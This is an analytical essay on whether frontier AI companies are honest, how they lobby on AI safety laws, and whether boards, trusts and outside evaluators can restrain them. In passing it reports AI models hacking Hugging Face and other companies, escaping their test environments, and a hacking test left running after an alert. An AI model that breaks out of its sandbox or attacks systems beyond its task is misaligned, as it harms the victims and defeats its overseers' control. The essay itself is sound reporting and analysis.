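Publishing a damaging finding is stronger evidence of a company's honesty if the finding would otherwise have stayed secret. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or evasive, and that a candid company would publish a damaging finding 80% of the time. If an evasive company would publish it 40% of the time, because others might reveal it first, publication raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the company is candid from 50% to 67%. If an evasive company would publish it only 10% of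 the time, because nobody else knows about it, the estimate rises to 89%.

OpenAI's admission in July is closer to the first case. Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack back to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day before the admission, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment. In September it reported a further escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

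Anthropic's admissions are closer to the second case, since the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. The company could probably have told them privately and said nothing publicly, though OpenAI's confession the week before had made silence riskier. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, joked that Anthropic was boasting: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also asks whether the announcement was marketing. The suspicion is fair, because the July post compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. But marketing doesn't explain the September post, in which Anthropic gave up its best excuse and admitted that its pre-release testing had given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

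An outsider has also been able to compare one of Anthropic's reports with the evidence behind it. In March 2026 the company let METR read the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places. Neither Anthropic nor the reviewers knew at the time about the missed break-in from January, which involved an early version of the same model.

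## Whether companies support laws that would bind them

A company that lobbies on a bill has to state what it wants in some detail, often in a signed letter, so its lobbying is a better guide to its motives than its speeches are. If the warnings of catastrophe are a bid for regulatory capture, the companies would be likely to ask for rules that cost smaller rivals more than them. If the companies resist restraint, they would be likely to oppose any rule that would bind them. If Anthropic's admirers are right about it, it would be likely to support strong rules even when they cost it money.

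A company can also oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, or back a weak one because nothing stronger can pass. Either explanation is more believable if the company says what it would accept instead, and then supports that when a legislator proposes it.

### Whether the bills spared small developers

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it left out smaller models, which he thought could be just as dangerous. His objection is evidence against the claim that the bill was designed to crush start-ups.

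Later bills also spared small firms. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, has a $500 million revenue threshold. New York's legislature first based the RAISE Act's threshold on what a developer spent on computing power for training, but the final amendments replaced this with California's revenue figure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on catastrophic risk, requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

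These thresholds protect start-ups, but not companies that have just outgrown them. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be trivial for the leading companies, but it would take 4% of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million. The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore more plausible when a mid-sized company makes it. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has accused some large companies of using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that lock out smaller competitors. Mistral still signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

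### Where each company stood

The table relies mainly on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026. A dash means the company has no known public position, though it may have lobbied in private.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
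| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed | No stance on the bill, but asked the state not to add its own requirements | Opposed through a trade group | — | — |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Welcomed it once signed | Welcomed it once signed | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | — |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed the safety chapter only |
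| Federal override of state laws (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Preferred federal rules | Supported | — |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | — |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) | Circulated its own draft | Supports parts | — | — | — |

Signing the EU code is the weakest evidence of the seven. The AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply.

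### Anthropic's support for state laws

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a disaster instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand, and it objected to a proposed new agency. The legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic gave the bill more support than Google, Meta or OpenAI did, but only after helping to weaken it.

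Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic already did most of this, so the law would require few changes from it while holding its rivals to similar standards. But OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks by then, and neither endorsed the bill.

Anthropic's early doubts about the RAISE Act don't fit well with the charge of regulatory capture. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position on the bill, but complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the bill, answered that it didn't apply to smaller companies. Clark may have been using them as an excuse, but a firm that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have had no reason to object on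 their behalf.

The fight over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, was a harder test. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed preemption, although the White House sided with the companies that wanted it. Anthropic repeated its position in June 2026, telling Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic also said in 2025 that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. The two positions are compatible if the federal law is rigorous.

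### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including the California and Illinois laws Anthropic had endorsed, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's. But California's law uses such figures mainly to decide what companies must assess and report, and figures that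 work well for that may be far too high for deciding when to stop a model. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so to block the model responsible, a government would have had to persuade a judge that something much worse was about to happen.

The Commerce Department would have to make that case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The most detailed criticism is Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). He points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now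 to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one.

Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would also override state frontier laws but would set standards for the evaluators who assess companies. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set such standards or define what counts as a safe model. Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules fell behind the technology, although Clark had recently said that AI might be fully improving itself within a year. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

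Anthropic's draft could give legislators a reason to drop the stronger FRONTIER Act, because it is a weaker alternative from the company best known for safety. Anthropic could defend the draft as a bill that might pass. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings that September as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by the middle of that month, none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. But members of both parties were already sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic wasn't choosing between a weak bill and nothing.

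The government's treatment of Anthropic gives the company a better excuse. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend Fable 5 within days of release. After that, Anthropic might reasonably want a judge to check the department's decisions, as might anyone who fears that a president will use safety powers against companies he dislikes. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce the rules against everyone. Requiring a judge's approval would address the fear of abuse, but that fear doesn't explain why the judge should weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of releasing it.

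Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's part on state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation that would limit the pace of AI development. Those principles go well beyond the draft's rules for blocking a model.

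The draft looks like resistance to restraint rather than capture in the usual sense, because it would make a small rival's model just as hard to block as Anthropic's. Anthropic's record before October 2026 fits its admirers' view better, although most of the laws it supported required little that it wasn't already doing. Anthropic has not yet supported a bill that would let the government easily stop one of the company's models.

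### OpenAI's changes of position

Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for a federal licensing system and outside audits for the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A licence is a form of government approval, so he had reversed his main proposal.

OpenAI's lobbying had been closer to Altman's later view all along. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a risky use. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 on the grounds that Congress, not a state, should deal with such risks. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it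 now that lawmakers were considering it.

OpenAI's preference for federal law would explain its opposition to SB 1047 if it had meanwhile worked for a similar law in Congress. Instead, in 2025 it backed preempting state laws before there was any federal safety law to replace them. It also wrote to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", and asked California to align its requirements with federal and international ones.

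OpenAI's position changed in 2026. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and on 15 September it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including compulsory outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time it had supported a federal mandate of that kind. The audits would bind OpenAI, so its support counts against the view that it always resists restraint. But it took this position only after the summer's hacking incidents, and the bill would give it the single set of national rules it had long wanted.

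A June discussion draft of the same bill would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). By October, safety campaigners were citing the FRONTIER Act as the standard that Anthropic's draft failed to meet. OpenAI therefore publicly supported more of the stronger bill than Anthropic did, which is surprising given the two companies' records.

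From 2023 to 2025 OpenAI mostly resisted laws that would restrain it. It did propose licences, which tend to favour established firms, but if the proposal had been an attempt at regulatory capture, the company would have kept asking for them.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google opposed SB 1047 directly, saying it would burden developers and stifle innovation. It also opposed the EU's plan to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, and argued that regulators should concentrate on how people use them. On later state bills, the opposition came from trade associations. TechNet, which represents Google, argued that SB 53's reporting requirements could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Another association that includes Google and Meta opposed the Illinois bill.

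An association's letter is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter, because members join for many reasons and any one of them may disagree with the majority. But an association lets a company oppose a popular bill without signing anything, and neither Google nor Meta is known to have contradicted these letters. Hassabis has asked governments to take AI risk as seriously as climate change, while Google and its associations have opposed most attempts to do so by law. This is the widest gap between public statements and lobbying at any of the five companies, and it is consistent with Google resisting restraint. Hassabis doesn't control Google's lobbyists, so the gap is stronger evidence about Google than about him.

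Meta lobbied against SB 1047, fought the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups and declined to sign the EU code. Its leaders mostly dismissed catastrophic risk in those years, so its lobbying was at least consistent with what they said. Meta also had a fair objection to SB 1047's original shutdown rule. It gave away models that anyone could alter, and no developer, large or small, can shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. But that objection doesn't apply to laws that mainly require a company to publish its safety plans. Meta's record looks more like resistance to restraint than any other company's does.

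Musk, who owns xAI, supported SB 1047 in a 2024 post. Most of the industry opposed the bill, which would have covered xAI's largest models. xAI later signed the safety chapter of the EU code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It has said nothing publicly about the other laws, and Musk's one post is too little to show what the company would do now.

### Money in the 2026 elections

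A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs in AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

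A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in that network, and by July Amodei had given $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even so, the gift can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave more of its remaining funds for candidates.

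Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That total includes money from donors who were trying to defeat each other. The leading companies would probably not have funded both sides if they had a common plan to capture their regulators.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge's count from federal records puts their combined spending on the race a little lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

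OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any super PAC, and a company can't dictate how its executives spend their own money. But Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which opposes pre-release safety testing and liability requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute. He was therefore paying to fight the sort of law that OpenAI had begun to endorse. His millions are a more costly signal than the company's endorsements, but they signal his own views and not necessarily those of Altman, who said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

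The November results bore Altman out. A $4.8 million effort to elect a Republican senator in South Carolina failed, and most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. But Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly change who won. Those donations may still buy the group a hearing from the winners when Congress takes up the next AI bill.

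## Whether boards and trusts can stop a company

Someone inside an AI company needs the authority to hold back a model that is both dangerous and profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up bodies that are supposed to have this authority. Such a body is useful only if it can block a profitable release, if the people who want the release can't get rid of the body first, and if its members are willing to act. Legal documents mostly settle the first two points. There is very little evidence on the third, because only one board has ever dismissed the head of a frontier AI company, and he returned within days.

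### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had strong formal powers. Investors had no votes, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. The six directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and nobody outside the board could remove them. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

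They gave the public no examples. Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and without Altman that sale was in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Altman returned four days after the board fired him. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

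The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it. It failed because employees and Microsoft, who had no votes, could take away nearly everything that made OpenAI worth controlling. A board in that position can be legally right and still be left with a company that has no staff.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

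If the review was right, this was not a case of a safety board trying to stop a dangerous company and losing, though people often tell it that way. A board that blocked a particular model and explained why might keep more of the staff on its side. But trust and safety are hard to separate here. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by the company's safety board. The company's top lawyer did not recall saying so. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells colleagues about safety reviews, they have a safety problem, even if no current model frightens them.

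Altman had also complained to Helen Toner, one of the four, about her CSET report, which credited Anthropic with more restraint than OpenAI. He thought a director should not criticise OpenAI in public. That is an ordinary view for a chief executive, but this board's job was to judge OpenAI by its mission.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking a promise to run it as a charity. By then he owned a competitor, so he stood to gain from slowing OpenAI down. But the case forced people to testify under oath and produced documents outsiders would never otherwise have seen.

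Sutskever testified in October 2025 that before the dismissal he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Murati. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not friendly with Altman. He also testified that after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

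This testimony supports WilmerHale's finding that the dispute was about honesty. It also makes the board look weaker than its legal powers suggested, because a director who had lost confidence in the chief executive felt he could not safely say so until there was a favourable majority.

The court also released extracts from Brockman's diary. In 2017 he wrote that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk would be morally bankrupt. OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

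In January 2026 the judge found enough evidence to send the case to a jury. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this. Musk is one of the world's richest men and had pursued the case for two years, but it ended without a decision on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promise.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, although a stake that size would normally be too small to give it control.

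The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI announced a similar power in 2024 but could have withdrawn it. It has now promised a state official that the committee will have this power, and the official could take OpenAI to court for breaking the promise. The attorney general's suit over the attack on Hugging Face suggests that such a lawsuit is a real possibility.

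Delaware's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI also needed, obtained another condition that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Most public benefit corporations have no such rule.

Management still makes the day-to-day decisions about releases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but if it does nothing, any release he approves goes ahead.

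A committee that can only object to a release depends on someone telling it about problems. If it had to approve every release, it could refuse until it had seen the test results. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026, the committee could hardly have intervened unless someone had chosen to tell it about the alert.

The foundation's board appoints the committee, and many of that board's members also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks this arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for people who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added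 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The foundation's board could presumably replace both of them if it wanted a more compliant committee.

There is no public record of the committee halting a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its safety chief gave the public explanation. The committee may be idle, or managers may drop models they expect it to reject, in which case its power has an effect that outsiders can't see. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the committee has asked for changes.

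### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's structure changed when it listed its shares in November 2026, so most older descriptions are out of date. It now has five classes of common stock, which separate ownership from control. The table is based on the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
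|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
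| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Shareholders fill the other three by a general vote, which the founders control through their single Class F share. An investor who bought every Class A share the founders and employees didn't own would still lose that vote. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

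If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, so public investors could decide a question that deadlocked the founders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any new group of shareholders trying to take over.

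The listing increased the founders' power over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, describes the arrangement six weeks before the listing, when ordinary shareholders elected two directors and holders of preferred shares (a class sold to investors) elected one. The founders now control all three seats.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust for "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the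 Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has advised the US government on national security.

The trustees are experienced people with reputations to protect, and none needs Anthropic's money. But none became known for work in AI. If Anthropic's engineers told them a model was safe, they would need independent advice to dispute it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

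*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would not normally allow this, but the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. The notice gives Amodei, a founder, the chance to object to a trustee before the appointment, but it does not give her a veto.

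The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It is hard to tell whether the trustees are independent until there is a disagreement, because trustees who share the founders' outlook will act the same way whether or not they are.

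### If the trust and the founders disagreed about a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in billions of dollars. Amodei and the other founders think it's safe enough to sell, but the trustees want two more months of tests.

The trustees can't directly forbid the release, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They have indirect power over releases because they can give advice and choose directors.

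The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elected, because the law requires those directors to use their own judgment. If all four agreed with the trustees, they could outvote the other three and order the company to wait. They could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and the founders could not remove them for it. If one of the four sided with the founders, the founders would win 4 to 3, at least until the trust replaced that director.

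The trust also needs all four of its seats filled to have a majority. In early October one had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Zinner adds that under the final prospectus, one of the four seats needs a further approval. If someone friendly to the founders could withhold that approval, the trust's majority would be less secure than it looks.

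To do any of this, the directors would first have to know about the release. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for such decisions to go to the board. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe enough, and told the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven founders. The board has a committee on safety and risk. Its members in October were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and so comes from an industry where companies need permission before they can sell a product.

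The trust would therefore probably win at first, if its directors learned of the plan in time and acted together. The founders' best response would be to get rid of the trust.

### Whether the founders and employees can override the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School similarly said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that in a fight over delaying a powerful model by a couple of months, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

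On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove most of the directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic did not rule out an override of the trust there, but it also did not say whether the "limited matters" on which employees vote include the trust.

How much the founders need the employees depends on which shares Anthropic counts in the shareholders' vote. If the Class F share counts, the founders already have a majority and need nobody else. If only Class A shares count, even the founders and employees together would probably need other investors' votes. The founders own about 10% of the company and the employees, by NPR's estimate of the value of their shares, about 15%. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund own about 33% in non-voting shares, so the founders and employees would have a little over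 a third of the Class A votes. The alliance that Mowshowitz and Tallarita describe would be exactly enough if Class E shares also give employees a vote on the trust's future. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, which suggests that they do.

The claim that the founders can override the trust if they have enough support is therefore well founded. It is less certain that the support must come from employees.

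The need for all seven founders to agree protects the trust more than the shareholder vote does, because any one founder could block an override. Suppose each founder has a 90% chance of supporting an override, independently of the others. All seven would then support it only 48% of the time. If each of the trust's four directors also had a 90% chance of holding firm, all four would do so 66% of the time. But the founders have worked together for years and two of them are brother and sister, so they would be more likely to act as a group than if they decided independently.

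An override would also be slow and embarrassing. A listed company normally needs weeks to hold a shareholder vote, and Anthropic would have to say publicly that it wanted to abolish its own safeguard. The trust can therefore probably delay a release for some weeks against the founders' wishes, but it probably can't block one permanently if all seven founders and enough shareholders want it.

Nobody outside the company knows of a case in which the trust removed a director or its directors stopped a release. The more likely danger is that the trustees never object. Trustees who know they would lose a long fight have a reason to give way early, and the public would then see a trust that had never disagreed with the founders.

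### Pressure from people without votes

The directors who dismissed Altman lost to people who had no votes. Anthropic's employees have more at stake than OpenAI's did. NPR reports that their shares are worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 people. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Even without Class E shares, employees could put pressure on the trust's directors by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

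Many of the staff joined because of the company's mission, and some might threaten to leave if the founders released a model that the trustees thought dangerous. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have already said publicly how worried they are. In a dispute over safety, the staff might split rather than unite behind the chief executive as OpenAI's did.

Anthropic's business partners also have plenty of influence, even though they can't vote on general matters. Zinner reports that seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of new Class N shares alongside the public offering. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses payments. A partner that disliked a long delay could make it harder for Anthropic to get financing without needing a vote. Zinner found no evidence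 that any partner has done this.

The founders have less reason than most executives to worry about the share price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and the Class F share lets them keep control even if they do. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and if the price fell to $40, the same seven people would still control the general vote. At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that each system is safe. The structure gives him unusual freedom to keep that promise, but gives other people much less power to make him keep it.

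### Google, Meta and SpaceX

At each of the other three companies, one or two people hold most of the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta, and Musk has a majority at SpaceX. These men could hold back a model, and the other shareholders could not remove them for it. If they wanted to release one, their boards could object, but they could replace the directors who did.

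Google once considered a stronger arrangement for DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. It agreed at the time to set up an ethics board, and DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly so that a single company would not control powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind still has internal councils that review its models, but their members work for the company.

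Meta has an Oversight Board of outsiders who can overturn its decisions about individual posts but have no authority over the release of AI models. The board shows that a company controlled by one man can give up a narrow power and accept rulings against it, though restoring a deleted photograph has almost no effect on Meta's business.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than these three, but the importance of a company's form can easily be exaggerated. A controlling founder who was frightened of a model could stop it faster than a trust and a board could, so the formal structures are useful mainly when the person in charge is wrong.

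### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial arm, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors have to weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose written in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

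The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who choose to give up profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as allowing a board to pursue the public mission along with shareholders' interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could delay a model and lose billions of dollars without much fear that shareholders would win a lawsuit.

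The law does far less to make unwilling directors give up profit. Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public can't sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity. The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Before it, they would have needed to own at least 2% of the company between them, a stake worth about $19 billion at its May 2026 valuation. For a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

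It did not make such a case much easier to win. A court will accept the directors' decision if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Suppose the directors released a model after reading a safety report that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, because they believed a more careless rival would otherwise take the lead. A judge would have trouble finding that no sensible person could agree with them, even if many sensible people thought they were wrong. A director with a personal interest is easier to challenge. Several of Anthropic's directors own a great deal of its stock, but Delaware law treats owning shares as a conflict only where it would create one in an ordinary company.

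The law also doesn't specify how to measure the benefit. Delaware requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but the company can choose its own standards and needs no outside audit unless its charter requires one. The experts who spoke to ABC News thought this gave Anthropic wide leeway to judge itself. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

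OpenAI has a stronger outside check than Anthropic in this respect, because a charity controls the company and attorneys general can enforce a charity's obligations. Anthropic's trust is a private arrangement, and no public official has comparable authority over it.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported that xAI had dropped the designation by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

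## Whether outside evaluators are independent

Directors, trustees and legislators can act on a danger only if they know about it, and a company's managers may not tell them. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices, could tell them instead. The evaluator is independent if it can reach and publish conclusions the company dislikes without being punished. Taking the company's money threatens that independence, and even an evaluator that takes none needs the company's permission to see most of what matters.

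### Who evaluates the companies, and on what terms

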